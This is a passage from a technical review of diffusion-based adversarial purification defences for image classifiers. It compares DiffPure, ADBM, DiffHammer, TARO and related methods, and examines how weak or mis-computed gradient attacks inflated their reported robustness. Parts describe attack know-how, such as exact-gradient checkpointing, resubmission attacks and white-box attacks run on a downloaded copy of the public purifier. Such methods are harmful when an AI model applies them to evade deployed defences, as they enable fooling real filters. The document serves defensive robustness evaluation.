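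In the StAdv comparison, Nie and colleagues used a bound of 0.05, but Dolatabadi and colleagues list 0.02 for their own tests. Adv. CRAIG therefore faced a weaker attack, and the 5.4 points probably understate DiffPure's lead over it. Adv. CRAIG may not have been the right baseline, though, since Laidlaw and colleagues also report a version of PAT that scored 64.5% on StAdv.

Copying scores also means the defences may not have been tested on the same images. In a separate comparison, Nie and colleagues checked their 512-image sample by running 11 adversarially trained classifiers on it under L-infinity attacks. Ten scored higher on the sample than on the full test set, and the average difference was 1.2 points. If the baselines in the three-attack table used the full test set, DiffPure was tested on slightly easier images. This hardly matters for a gap of 20 points or more, but it could explain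 DiffPure's whole lead over the StAdv specialist.

The L2 budget is also in some doubt, because the paper gives it as 1 but Nie and colleagues' conference slides give 0.5 for the same experiment. If DiffPure had faced 0.5 while the baselines faced 1, much of the L2 gain would be an artefact. The paper's figure is probably correct. In a separate test with another classifier and an L2 budget of 0.5, DiffPure scored 78.6%, eight points above its L-infinity score with that classifier. In the three-attack test, its L2 and L-infinity scores are within a point of each other. Blau and colleagues' similar purifier also scored almost the same at L-infinity 8/255 and L2 1. But DiffPure's t* differed between its two tests, so this evidence is not conclusive.

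### One noise level for three attacks

The three-attack test rightly used the same noise level, t*, for every attack, because in practice the noise level has to be set before anyone knows what kind of attack is coming. Nie and colleagues used a different t* for each norm in their other CIFAR-10 comparisons.

How much this matters depends on how much the best t* varies between attacks. Nie and colleagues tested this on a different classifier, a WideResNet-28-10. As t* grew, accuracy on clean images fell steadily, while accuracy under each attack rose to a peak and then fell. Accuracy peaked at a t* of 0.15 for StAdv and at 0.075 and 0.1 for the two norm-bounded attacks, though the paper seems to have swapped those last two values.

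StAdv needs the most noise in either case. On the schedule DiffPure uses for CIFAR-10, raising t* from 0.075 to 0.15 doubles the noise relative to the image. That is a substantial difference for a defence that is supposed to make no assumptions about the attack, since it means the best setting depends on the threat model even though the purifier's training doesn't.

Nie and colleagues do not explain why they chose 0.125 for the three-attack test. It looks like a compromise, since it lies between the best value for StAdv and the best values for the two norms. The compromise seems to have reduced accuracy only slightly. Under L-infinity, DiffPure scored 70.0% at 0.125, against 70.6% at 0.1 with the WideResNet. But a value that works well against three known attacks may not work well against a fourth.

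Blau and colleagues had to readjust their purifier for this reason. Against adversarial attacks, they ran it from step 140, which corresponds roughly to a t* of 0.14. To outperform other defences on common corruptions such as motion blur, snow and changes in contrast, which are unseen but not adversarial, they had to lower the starting point to between steps 30 and 90.

### What three attacks can and cannot show

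If the attacks were nearly as strong as possible, the result would be important. A purifier trained on no attacks would have outperformed two specialists and matched a third, on two kinds of added perturbation and one kind of spatial distortion, with the same settings. It would also mean that the denoiser was helping, because the noise at this t* is too weak to hide a full L-infinity change on its own.

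However, every accuracy in the table is an upper limit, and the evidence on attack strength is weakest for StAdv. Nie and colleagues ran several attacks under each norm but only StAdv for bending. Accuracy under L-infinity stopped falling once they averaged 5 noise draws per gradient, but under StAdv it took 20, the number they used.

Nie and colleagues also ran Square Attack, a black-box method that does not use gradients, to check whether DiffPure seemed robust only because its gradients were useless to an attacker. If so, an attack that doesn't need gradients should do better. DiffPure scored 85.4% against Square Attack under L-infinity and 88.0% under L2, well above its AutoAttack scores, which they took as a good sign. But a black-box attack can also fail because it is weak, and this one left even the undefended classifier at 21.4% under L2. They report no such check for StAdv.

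Even if the attacks were perfect, the test would cover a narrow range. Two of the three, L-infinity and L2, add something to pixel values, so the experiment covers only two basic kinds of change. It includes no L1 or low-frequency attacks. Nie and colleagues also left out three attacks from the Laidlaw comparison that supplied most of their baselines. One was a recolouring attack, and they acknowledge in their conclusion that DiffPure cannot handle colour-related corruptions. The other two search for adversarial images within an LPIPS limit.

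The perceptual attacks show that good scores on a few attacks can be misleading. PAT-self kept between 30.2% and 46.4% accuracy on the three attacks that Nie and colleagues used, and 71.0% under recolouring, but the stronger of the two perceptual attacks reduced it to 2.1%. Laidlaw and colleagues also trained a classifier on those four attacks, using whichever one raised its error most. It scored between 25.7% and 63.8% on them and 1.1% on the same perceptual attack. DiffPure might have done better on that attack, but its scores on three others don't show whether it would have.

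The table also leaves out union accuracy, which could be anywhere from 19.5% to 55.0% given the three published scores. The upper limit is the lowest of those scores. The lower limit assumes that any image DiffPure mislabels when clean also counts as a failure under every attack, and that the further losses of 18.2, 17.3 and 33.2 points fall on entirely different images. PAT-self's union accuracy was 21.9%, but that also covered recolouring.

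DiffPure's own scores also vary more across attacks than the term "threat-agnostic" implies. StAdv lowered its score by almost twice as many points as either norm-bounded attack did. Yet participants in Laidlaw and colleagues' study noticed StAdv's changes less often than the L-infinity changes, so StAdv was not simply the more obvious attack.

### A similar purifier with lower scores

In their main experiment, Blau and colleagues put their purifier in front of a WideResNet-28-10 classifier and attacked with PGD, using 20 noise draws per gradient. To make the attack computationally feasible, they used only every tenth denoising step, for a total of 14. This let them compute gradients directly through the whole purifier instead of using the adjoint method. The experiment included no spatial attack.

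The table compares the purifier with PAT and with two strong adversarially trained classifiers.

| Defence | L-infinity, 8/255 | L-infinity, 16/255 | L2, 1 | L2, 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purifier | 51.1 | 37.8 | 50.8 | 19.2 | 39.7 |
| PAT | 44.1 | 22.3 | 46.7 | 23.3 | 34.0 |
| Adversarial training, L-infinity at 8/255 | 66.4 | 34.8 | 41.9 | 9.6 | 38.2 |
| Adversarial training, L2 at 0.5 | 47.1 | 13.1 | 52.7 | 14.9 | 31.9 |

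The purifier has the best average but leads in only one of the four columns. This result is much more modest than DiffPure's and supports a weaker claim, that purification is a reasonable choice if the defender doesn't know which of these budgets to expect.

Blau and colleagues also report an average over unseen attacks only, on which the purifier scores 39.7% and the classifier trained on L-infinity scores 28.8%. But the purifier's average covers all four attack budgets, while the classifier's omits the one where it does best. On the three budgets that were new to both, the purifier averages 35.9%, which reduces its lead from about 11 points to about 7.

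Their supplementary results are harder to interpret. On the first 1,000 test images, the same 14-step purifier scored 61.5% and 43.7% under L-infinity and 63.6% and 43.6% under L2. The 43.6% under L2 is 24 points higher than in the main comparison, far more than the choice of images could account for. They say both sets of results come from white-box attacks with averaged gradients and do not explain the difference.

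Taken at face value, the main comparison puts Blau and colleagues' purifier about 20 points below DiffPure on the two budgets both papers tested. With the supplementary figures, the gap is seven to nine points. The smaller number of denoising steps is not the main reason, because using all 140 raised the supplementary scores by only 2.6 points at L-infinity 8/255 and 0.1 at L2 1. The samplers may differ in how much randomness they add, which can matter a great deal. DiffPure's L-infinity accuracy fell from 70.6% to 39.9% when Nie and colleagues made its denoising deterministic. But Blau and colleagues also add noise at every step, so a stronger attack, due to their direct gradients, is at least as likely an explanation.

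## The case that the robustness came from weak attacks

Every robustness score for DiffPure depends on how well someone attacked it, and sceptics argue that the early attacks were poor. In their view, training a purifier on clean images doesn't limit what an attacker may look for. If g is the purifier and f the classifier, a white-box attacker can treat the whole system as a single function f(g(x)), which takes an image and returns a label. The attacker can search this function for harmful inputs just as they would search f alone, however the developer trained g.

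On this view, the only evidence for a purifier's robustness is that attacks on it have failed, and those failures are informative only if the attacks were strong. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner explain in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a defender has to show that no attack works, because a single successful attack is enough to break the defense.

### The precedent of PixelDefend

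Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted in 2018. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that they denied the attacker a useful gradient but did not eliminate the images that fool the classifier. A gradient can become useless because some step has no derivative or is numerically unstable, because the defence is random, or because a long chain of network evaluations makes the gradient vanish or explode. Athalye and colleagues designed attacks around these problems and broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially.

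PixelDefend was among the seven. The classifier behind it labelled 95% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, but only 9% with PixelDefend in place under BPDA, an attack that approximates the purifier only when computing the gradient. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation in the forward pass too, the attack failed completely. So a purifier trained only on clean images could look fully robust to one gradient attack and have almost no defence against a slightly different one.

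"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" reports that Defense-GAN kept 55% accuracy on handwritten digits under attack. But it puts the accuracy of the defense's underlying principle at 0%, because the theoretically optimal attack failed only due to imperfections in the system.

### Getting a gradient through a diffusion model

DiffPure has all the features that obfuscate gradients. It runs a large network about 100 times in a row and draws fresh noise at every step, and Nie and colleagues computed its gradients with a numerical solver.

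DiffPure's evaluation used this adjoint method to save memory. The method's gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the solver. When Lee and Kim ran the same PGD+EOT attack on DiffPure, accuracy was 74.4% with the adjoint method and 46.8% with their own replacement for it. They saw a similar effect on SODEF, a defence that does not use diffusion. The classifier alone scored 53.7%. With SODEF added, it scored 57.8% against adjoint gradients, so the defence appeared to help, but it scored 49.3% against direct gradients, slightly worse than the classifier alone.

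Lee and Kim's replacement, the surrogate process, relies on a diffusion model's ability to remove the same amount of noise in many small steps or a few large ones. The attacker computes gradients through a shortened purifier, with perhaps 10 steps instead of 100, and then tests the finished image on the full one. These gradients are accurate for the shortened purifier, which differs slightly from the full one.

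Gradient checkpointing gives the exact gradient of the full purifier without storing the network's internal activations for every step. The attacker runs the purifier forwards and saves only the image after each step. The attacker then works backwards through the steps, rerunning the network on each saved image to recover that step's activations, computing the step's gradient, and discarding the activations. The reruns add up to one extra forward run of the purifier.

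Checkpointing is easy to get wrong. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found several errors in earlier attacks in *DiffBreak*, including a rounding problem. A widely used solver stores the diffusion time in one number format, and if the attack code uses another, the backward pass runs the network at slightly different times from the forward pass. On a test image at t* = 0.1, the resulting error was as large as the correct gradient.

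A related mistake affected the evaluation of MimicDiffusion, a 2024 purifier that builds its output from pure noise and uses the image only to guide the denoising. Its designers reported about 92% accuracy under attack. But the guidance is itself a gradient, which standard software does not differentiate through by default, so their attack had no meaningful gradient with respect to the image. When Kassis and colleagues restored that gradient, accuracy fell to between 26% and 28%, even with a majority vote over 128 purified copies.

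Randomness in the defence can weaken an attack even when the gradients are exact. Plain PGD keeps its step size fixed, whereas AutoAttack adjusts its step size according to its progress. *ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024), which mainly proposes a purifier trained on attacks, suggests that the defence's random draws may disturb this adjustment, because the classifier's error varies with the noise and a lucky draw can look like progress. With exact gradients and 20 draws per step for both attacks, DiffPure kept 62.7% accuracy under AutoAttack and 42.2% under PGD+EOT. PGD+EOT was also the stronger attack in the other norms the paper tested.

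### L-infinity accuracy under successive attacks

Li and colleagues collected DiffPure's scores on CIFAR-10 under five evaluations with the same L-infinity budget of 8/255. Accuracy on clean images was between 90% and 91% each time.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| BPDA | 81.4% |
| AutoAttack with adjoint gradients | 71.3% |
| Exact gradients, with too few steps or draws | 53.5% |
| PGD+EOT with the surrogate process | 51.1% |
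| PGD+EOT with exact gradients, 200 steps, 20 draws | 45.8% |

The second row is Nie and colleagues' result, and the third is from Huanran Chen and colleagues in 2023. The last row is Li and colleagues' attack, which runs the denoising network 400,000 times per image. It lowers DiffPure's score by more than 25 points from the original, at a budget that Nie and colleagues chose. The defence had not changed, so almost all of the fall comes from better attacks.

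The last two rows may exaggerate the advantage of exact gradients. In their own comparison, Lee and Kim report 46.8% for DiffPure under the surrogate process, only a point above Li and colleagues' figure. The 51.1% may come from a different classifier. Kassis and colleagues report 48.1% with exact gradients and 48.3% with the surrogate when they test each finished image once. Abandoning the adjoint method brought the biggest improvement.

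Other purifiers lost more accuracy. Guided purification modifies DiffPure by pulling the image back towards the incoming one at each denoising step, to preserve its content. Lee and Kim measured its robust accuracy at 75.6% under BPDA but 24.1% under PGD+EOT with surrogate gradients. The pull may well preserve the attack too. Yoon and colleagues' purifier fell from 66.9% to 33.5%, even though they had used no attacks to train it or to set its noise level.

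In Nie and colleagues' tests, deterministic denoising lowered DiffPure's score by about 31 points, which suggested that much of its robustness came from randomness. Under Li and colleagues' stronger attack, DiffPure scores 45.8% with random denoising and 41.2% with a deterministic sampler. Most of the apparent benefit of randomness probably came from weakening the earlier attack.

### One bad draw is enough

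Most of these evaluations purify the finished adversarial image once and check the label. But a randomised defence can classify the same image correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next, so a single run can overstate robustness against attackers who can submit the image again.

An image that fools the system with probability p on each attempt fails M times in a row with probability (1 − p)^M. At p = 0.2, it has an 80% chance of failing on one attempt and an 11% chance of failing on all ten of ten attempts. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) calls the danger from repeated attempts resubmission risk and gives account login as an example, since the attacker needs to succeed only once.

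Testing each image once cannot measure this risk. Suppose a defence scores 50% on single draws. If half the images always fool it and half never do, it also scores 50% against ten attempts. But if every image fools it half the time, it scores only 0.1% against ten. Wang and colleagues prove that an unbiased estimate of the risk over M attempts requires at least M test draws per image, and that with fewer draws the standard estimate tends to overstate robustness. This matters for DiffPure because 46% of the attacked images in their test fooled it on some draws but not others.

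They also argue that PGD+EOT handles this variation badly because it averages gradients across noise draws. Different draws can be vulnerable to different changes, so the averaged gradient may work against few of them. DiffHammer instead looks for the largest group of draws vulnerable to the same change. At each step, it estimates how likely each draw is to belong to that group and weights the draw's gradient by that probability. To save time, it combines the gradients at the purifier's output, where they are quick to compute, and sends the result back through one representative purification. Using the full gradients would have lowered DiffPure's average accuracy by another 3.5 points, but would have taken roughly ten times as much compute.

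Wang and colleagues attacked 512 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255, with ten draws per image. The table shows DiffPure's average accuracy over the draws and the share of images it labelled correctly on all ten.

| Attack | Average over draws | Correct on all ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 76.6% |
| BPDA | 70.7% | 36.7% |
| AutoAttack with an added loss on the denoising steps | 57.6% | 33.8% |
| PGD+EOT | 52.7% | 31.1% |
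| DiffHammer | 42.5% | 22.7% |

In the first row, DiffPure mislabels nearly a quarter of untouched images at least once in ten tries. The attack therefore accounts for only the fall from 76.6% to 22.7%. The drop from 91.0% to 76.6% happens without an attack, because DiffPure partly redraws every image and its results vary between tries.

Kassis and colleagues later found that the code for these experiments had its own gradient error. It ran the purifier forwards in small steps but computed gradients as if the steps had been larger. They repeated the comparison on 256 CIFAR-10 images with exact gradients and the same classifier design. Under plain AutoAttack, DiffPure was correct on all ten draws for only 17.2% of images, and guided purification scored 7.0%.

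However, their protocol is harsher than resubmitting a finished image ten times. They ran ten purifications at each of up to 100 steps of the search and stopped at the first mistake, so an image could face as many as 1,000 purifications. An image that fails on one purification in a hundred will usually survive ten but almost never 1,000. When they ran only 20 steps and tried the finished image 20 times, 35.2% of images survived. Some of the increase from 17.2% is due to the shorter search, but 17.2% probably understates DiffPure's accuracy against ten real attempts.

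How much resubmission matters depends on the application. A login system can lock an account after a few failures, but a spam filter usually can't stop someone from sending the same picture again, so even a small failure rate in the filter is serious.

The obvious remedy is to purify the image several times and take a majority vote. With ten copies, DiffPure kept 39.5% accuracy under Kassis and colleagues' attack. With 128 copies it kept 47.7%, but purifying them took 26.5 seconds on a data-centre graphics card, compared with 5.3 seconds for one copy. Their low-frequency attack, which is not limited by an L-infinity budget, reduced the accuracy of the same voting defence far more.

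### Whether the attack steers the diffusion model

Kassis and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for these failures. They claim to prove that ordinary gradient attacks target the diffusion model itself and turn it into a generator of adversarial images. Advocates, by contrast, usually say that a purifier pulls images back towards natural ones, so an attacker can only try to find changes that survive purification.

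Their proof starts from the probability that the classifier mislabels the purified image x̂:

Q(x) = ∫ P(wrong label | x̂) · p(x̂ | x) dx̂

Here p(x̂ | x) is the probability that the purifier turns the incoming image x into x̂. (The original follows the whole denoising path, but only its endpoint reaches the classifier.) An attacker who wants to increase Q follows its gradient:

∇Q(x) = ∫ P(wrong label | x̂) · ∇ₓ p(x̂ | x) dx̂

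The classifier's term does not depend on x, so the attacker can increase Q only by changing which images the purifier produces. The last part of the proof shows that averaging ordinary gradients over many noise draws estimates the gradient of Q, with an error that shrinks as the number of draws grows. PGD+EOT therefore already follows the right direction without any special treatment of the diffusion model.

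The theorem is correct under the paper's smoothness assumptions, but it proves less than the paper claims. It describes the attacker as optimising the diffusion model's weights "implicitly", but the weights stay fixed. The attacker only chooses an input for which the network produces different outputs.

The theorem can't show that the weakness lies in the diffusion model, because its proof applies unchanged to a purifier that only adds a little noise. The attacker can still increase Q only by changing that purifier's output, but there is no diffusion model to steer, and every mistake is due to the classifier.

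The theorem also doesn't show that the attack must succeed, because it sets no minimum on how far an attacker can shift the output within a given budget. A perfect denoiser would satisfy the assumptions, yet small changes to its input would rarely move its output to another class. Only measurements can establish how far the output shifts, and for DiffPure they show that the shift is often large enough for the attack to succeed.

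The theorem undermines the idea that the purifier is a fixed filter. It also supports the practical prediction that more elaborate attacks should offer little advantage once the gradients are right. One such attack is *DiffAttack* (2023), which adds a loss at intermediate denoising steps to disrupt the reconstruction. With exact gradients and a majority vote of ten, Kassis and colleagues measured 39.5% robust accuracy for DiffPure under both DiffAttack and plain AutoAttack. DiffHammer lowered it to 38.3%, a difference of three images.

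When a single error in ten draws counted as a successful attack, DiffHammer cut accuracy to 10.2%, while plain AutoAttack cut it to 17.2%. Kassis and colleagues attribute the difference to random variation. But the gap is 18 images out of 256, which is rather large for chance, and DiffHammer was designed to find a weakness shared among the draws. It had no such advantage on guided purification, and it was clearly worse against the majority vote.

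Both theories can be partly right. The averaged gradient points in the best direction for a small step, but Wang and colleagues' theorem concerns where the whole search ends. They prove that if two groups of draws have sufficiently different weak points, following the averaged gradient can end at a compromise that works less well than attacking either group alone.

### What withstood the better attacks

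Defenders of purification can reply that accuracy fell a long way but did not collapse. At this budget, the undefended classifier scores zero and PixelDefend scored 9%, while DiffPure still labels over 40% of images correctly when tested on single draws. The figure also seems to have settled. When Li and colleagues doubled the number of noise draws and then the number of attack steps, accuracy stayed between 45.6% and 46.2%. Lee and Kim (46.8%) and Kassis and colleagues (48.1%) got similar results with different methods of computing gradients. Kassis and colleagues' comparison lists 46.9% for *DiffAttack*. DiffHammer's average is a little lower, at 42.5%. A better attack could still appear, but the estimates are much more stable than they were between 2022 and 2023.

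An experiment by Li and colleagues also gives direct evidence that the remaining robustness does not come from the length of the denoising chain. They shortened the deterministic version of DiffPure from 100 denoising steps to one, which removes the memory problem and makes the gradient easy to compute. Accuracy barely changed, from 41.2% with 100 steps to 41.4% with one. If the long chain had only made a much weaker defence hard to attack, accuracy should have fallen sharply when it was shortened.

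The defenders get their best results against attackers who can't see inside the system. Li and colleagues tested DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with three attacks that only submit images and observe the output, all within the L-infinity budget of 8/255. RayS and Square search by trial and error, and were allowed 5,000 steps each. SPSA estimates a gradient from many small random changes to the image. Li and colleagues also ran a transfer attack, which submits adversarial images made for the bare classifier to the defended one.

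| Defence | Clean images | RayS | Square | SPSA | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0% | 6.6% | 2.4% | 1.4% | – |
| Best adversarially trained classifier | 93.3% | 81.9% | 76.3% | 82.1% | 90.3% |
| DiffPure | 92.5% | 90.9% | 90.5% | 90.3% | 90.2% |

DiffPure averages 90.5% accuracy over the four attacks, about two points below its accuracy on clean images. (Li and colleagues report 90.9%, but that average includes the clean images.) The adversarially trained classifier averages 82.7%. The query attacks were strong enough to nearly destroy the undefended classifier's accuracy. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos, DiffPure averaged 92.2% on the same attacks.

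This is useful protection against an attacker who has no access to the defence and no knowledge of it, but it is weaker evidence about what harmful images exist. Athalye and colleagues list a black-box attack that outperforms a white-box one as a warning sign of obfuscated gradients, and DiffPure has never shown that sign. But DiffPure also passed this check in Nie and colleagues' original tests, and its white-box score turned out to be about 25 points too high. The check can expose a very bad gradient attack, but passing it doesn't mean the attack was good. Trial-and-error searches may also struggle with random defences, as AutoAttack does, because a change can look helpful on one random draw and useless on the next.

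The transfer attack is the easiest of the four to improve. Its images were designed to fool a classifier with no purifier in front of it. DiffPure's CIFAR-10 diffusion model is publicly available, so an attacker who suspects that a system uses it can download a copy, put it in front of a similar classifier and run the full white-box attack on that pair before submitting any images.

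## The case that purifiers should be trained on attacks

Some researchers accept that DiffPure is weaker than it first looked and blame its training on clean images. Its diffusion model was trained on clean images with Gaussian noise added, but when it is used as a purifier, the images have been attacked before the noise is added. Li and colleagues argue that this difference misleads the denoiser. Their argument fits the earlier calculation that the noise leaves a full L-infinity attack largely intact.

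Their remedy is to train the denoiser on attacked images. This resembles adversarial training, but they claim that a purifier trained on one kind of attack also resists other kinds better than a purifier trained on clean images does.

### How ADBM works

Li and colleagues call their purifier ADBM, short for adversarial diffusion bridge model. Each training step takes a clean image x, adds an attack δ, and then adds Gaussian noise up to the diffusion time t*, as DiffPure does. The "bridge" is a path from this noisy attacked image back to x. Let σ² = (1 − α)/α be the noise variance relative to the image, and let σ*² be its value at t*. After rescaling to full contrast, an image on the path is

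x + σ · noise + (σ²/σ*²) · δ

At t* the last coefficient is 1, so the whole attack is present. During denoising, the attack shrinks in proportion to the noise variance, and both reach zero at the clean image. The schedule takes this form because nobody can separate δ from the rest of the incoming image when the purifier is in use, so the rule for each denoising step must not depend on δ.

An ordinary diffusion model learns to predict the noise, and subtracting the prediction gives an estimate of the clean image. ADBM's network learns to predict the noise plus (σ/σ*²) · δ, so the subtraction should remove the attack as well. With t* = 0.1 and attacks of 8/255, the extra term stays below 0.2, while the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The new task is so close to the old one that Li and colleagues could fine-tune DiffPure's existing model in 30,000 steps, about a tenth of the original training.

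To make the attacks, each training step draws one diffusion time and one set of noise, computes the purifier's estimate of the clean image, and passes it to the classifier. Three PGD steps then adjust δ to increase the classifier's error, within an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Finally, the training step updates the purifier to map the result back to x. Keeping the random draws fixed during each training step avoids the extra computation of averaging over many draws. The classifier's weights never change, so ADBM can still go in front of an existing classifier.

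Most of the improvement comes from how the attacks are made, not simply from extra training. In one variant, Li and colleagues generated attacks without the classifier. In two others, they let the diffusion time or the noise vary during the attack. All three averaged about 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 49.1% for DiffPure and 53.5% for the full method.

Li and colleagues also prove that if ADBM's training loss were zero, a single denoising step would recover the clean image exactly, whereas the corresponding bound for DiffPure always includes the full size of the attack. But ADBM's loss can't reach zero, because several clean images could produce the same noisy one. The loss is also an average over the training attacks, so a low value doesn't guarantee robustness to other kinds of attack.

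### How much ADBM gained

The table compares DiffPure with ADBM, which was trained only on L-infinity attacks. Li and colleagues attacked both with their exact-gradient version of PGD+EOT. The attack budgets on CIFAR-10 and SVHN were 8/255 for L-infinity, 12 for L1 and 1 for L2. ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, has larger images, and its budgets were 4/255, 75 and 2.

| Dataset | L-infinity (seen) | L1 (unseen) | L2 (unseen) |
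|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 42.2% → 47.7% | 44.3% → 49.6% | 60.8% → 63.3% |
| SVHN | 39.7% → 47.9% | 46.1% → 51.2% | 63.3% → 65.7% |
| ImageNet-100 | 22.2% → 25.2% | 55.5% → 58.6% | 58.4% → 61.3% |

On CIFAR-10, accuracy on clean images fell only slightly, from 92.5% to 91.9%. The robust scores are averages of three runs on 512 images, with standard deviations of about two points. If the runs were independent, the standard error of each gain would be between 1.5 and 1.8 points. The L-infinity and L1 gains are about three times that or more. The L2 gain of 2.5 points could be chance, but gains of similar size on the other two datasets make that less likely.

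L2 attacks are a fairly easy test of generality. The training attacks could have an L2 length of up to 1.74 on CIFAR-10, well above the test budget of 1, so many L2 attacks look like fainter versions of what the purifier had already trained on. The L1 attack differs more from the training attacks because Li and colleagues set its sparsity to 0.95, which concentrates each step on about one value in twenty. ADBM gained almost as much against these sparser changes (5.3 points) as against the attacks it trained on (5.5 points), so it learned more than how to remove faint noise spread across the whole image.

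ADBM might, however, have learned to clean more aggressively, which would help against every kind of added noise. DiffPure can do this without attack training if it uses more noise. When Li and colleagues raised its t* from 0.10 to 0.13, L-infinity accuracy rose from 42.2% to 47.9%, which matches ADBM, and clean accuracy fell from 92.4% to 89.8%. So for the same L-infinity robustness, training on attacks kept clean accuracy about two points higher, a modest improvement. They did not report how the extra noise affected L1 and L2 accuracy, so the same comparison isn't possible for the unseen attacks.

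### Larger gains in later purifiers

Before ADBM, Lin, Li and colleagues (2024) combined the two defences in *Adversarial Training on Purification (AToP)*, which fine-tuned purifiers using the classifier's error as the training signal. Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *AMRM-Pure*, credit this approach with improving robustness to both seen and unseen attacks. But according to Li and colleagues, AToP's designers found it ineffective for diffusion models, which suggests that the benefit depends on the type of purifier.

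Dou and colleagues applied the idea to models that hide some patches of an image and reconstruct them from the rest. They found that even small attacks make these reconstructions much worse. Their purifier therefore adjusts the incoming image in small steps to reduce the reconstruction error, then passes the adjusted image to the classifier. They tested two models, a masked autoencoder (MAE) and MaskDiT, which combines masking with diffusion.

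Each purifier has a clean-trained and an attack-trained version. To make the attack-trained version, Dou and colleagues generated L-infinity attacks against the whole system and then updated the purifier so that the classifier labelled the attacked images correctly. The training target is the correct label, not the clean image as in ADBM, so the purifier can produce any image that the classifier labels correctly. The table gives accuracy before and after the attack training.

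| Model and dataset | L-infinity (seen) | L2 (unseen) |
|---|---|---|
| MAE, CIFAR-10 | 40.5% → 45.2% | 53.5% → 60.7% |
| MaskDiT, CIFAR-10 | 50.6% → 62.1% | 64.5% → 73.6% |
| MaskDiT, CIFAR-100 | 24.4% → 29.9% | 36.5% → 43.3% |
| MaskDiT, SVHN | 46.6% → 55.9% | 66.4% → 70.2% |
| MaskDiT, ImageNet | 32.3% → 36.9% | 45.6% → 51.2% |

Accuracy against unseen L2 attacks rose in every row, sometimes by more than L-infinity accuracy. Against unseen L1 attacks on CIFAR-10, the attack-trained MaskDiT scored 65.1% and ADBM scored 49.6%. But Dou and colleagues give no L1 score for the clean-trained MaskDiT, so this lead could come from the different model and cleaning method.

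MaskDiT's 11.6-point gain on CIFAR-10 also depends heavily on the number of diffusion steps. With 25 steps, the attack-trained version scored 62.1% and the clean-trained one 50.6%. With 15 or 20 steps, the two were within a point of each other, and with 30 the gap was 6.5 points. When Dou and colleagues instead purified images as DiffPure does, by adding noise and then removing it, attack training raised the same model's accuracy from 43.0% to 47.6%, a gain close to ADBM's. The paper also reports three different accuracies, 69.6%, 73.6% and 75.5%, for what appears to be the same L2 test of the attack-trained MaskDiT in front of a WideResNet-70-16.

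A more serious concern is that the attack may have been too weak. Dou and colleagues attacked their purifier using the same PGD+EOT settings as Li and colleagues, with exact gradients. But this purifier changes each pixel value by a fixed amount, using only the sign of the reconstruction error's gradient. The derivative of a sign is zero almost everywhere, so an attacker can't use exact gradients to learn how those changes depend on the input. An attack that works well on DiffPure may therefore be much weaker against this purifier.

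*DBLP* (Huang, Alsinglawi and Al-qudah, 2025) applied ADBM's bridge formula to a faster generative model. Its purifier works on a compressed version of the image, needs only a few denoising steps, and uses an edge map of the incoming image to preserve detail. The training attacks had an L-infinity budget of 4/255 and targeted a ResNet-50 classifier without the denoiser in front of it, so they were not adaptive.

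On CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues report 58.4% under L-infinity attacks, 64.4% under L1 and 59.4% under L2, and describe L1 and L2 as unseen. The L1 score is nearly 15 points above ADBM's. Their table bolds the L2 score as the best, but ADBM's 63.3% and DiffPure's 60.8% are both higher. They don't state which attack or budgets they used for these three scores, and the other purifiers' scores match those in Li and colleagues' paper, so the comparison may mix attacks of different strengths.

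Huang and colleagues' ImageNet results suggest that the attacks they tested against were weak. DBLP kept 75.6% accuracy under PGD at 4/255 with 100 steps, only 2.6 points below its clean accuracy. At 8/255 with 200 steps, it kept 74.2%. A strong attack should reduce accuracy more when its budget doubles. Even if the results are taken at face value, most of this robustness doesn't come from training on attacks. When Huang and colleagues replaced their attack-based training loss with the standard one for this type of model, accuracy fell by 2.1 points to 73.5%.

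### TARO with and without attack data

Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, compare clean-trained and attack-informed versions of the same purifier. TARO starts with the incoming image and repeatedly moves it towards a target computed by a clean-trained diffusion model. To get the target, it adds a little noise to one copy of the image and more to another, and denoises both. The result from the noisier copy, u_c, has lost more of the attack but also more detail. The other result, u_f, keeps more of both. The target is

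u_c + γ · (u_f − u_c)

With γ = 1 the target is simply u_f, and a larger γ exaggerates the detail that separates the two.

The attack-informed version adds AAOpt, an earlier method by Wesego and Rooshenas. AAOpt uses a second model trained on the changes attacks make to images. At each step, it favours a cleaned image whose difference from the input looks like a typical attack. A third version uses no attack data but adds a regulariser that penalises disagreement between u_f and u_c.

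The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10. The first two columns of scores use PGD+EOT with a simplified gradient, and the last uses AutoAttack with EOT and gradients through the whole purifier.

| Version | Attack data | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | L-infinity, full gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TARO | No | 88.3% | 69.2% | 71.1% |
| TARO with regulariser | No | 87.8% | 89.0% | – |
| AAOpt alone | Yes | 85.1% | 86.4% | 85.5% |
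| TARO with AAOpt | Yes | 86.9% | 88.2% | 87.5% |

Evaluations with the simplified gradient suggest that clean-trained TARO is excellent against L-infinity attacks but weak against L2 attacks. Either training on attack data or using the regulariser closes that gap, so the L2 weakness doesn't show that a purifier needs to be trained on attacks.

The pattern is also suspicious because this L2 budget is usually easier to defend against than the L-infinity one. In the same comparison, DiffPure scores 51.3% under L-infinity and 82.1% under L2. An L2 change of 0.5 fits easily within the L-infinity budget if it is spread evenly across the image, so changes very similar to the successful L2 attacks were probably available to the L-infinity attacker too. If so, the L-infinity attack missed them, and the 88.3% score is too high.

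The test with full gradients supports this, reducing TARO's L-infinity accuracy by 17 points, to 71.1%. TARO cleans an image by repeatedly following a gradient, so an accurate attack has to calculate how each of those gradients would change with the input. The simplified attack approximates the whole process with a single step. Such shortcuts can be very misleading. In its designers' tests, one version of CLIPure, another purifier that optimises the image, had 91.1% robust accuracy. The attack in those tests treated the inner gradients as constants, and when Wesego and Rooshenas corrected this, accuracy fell to zero.

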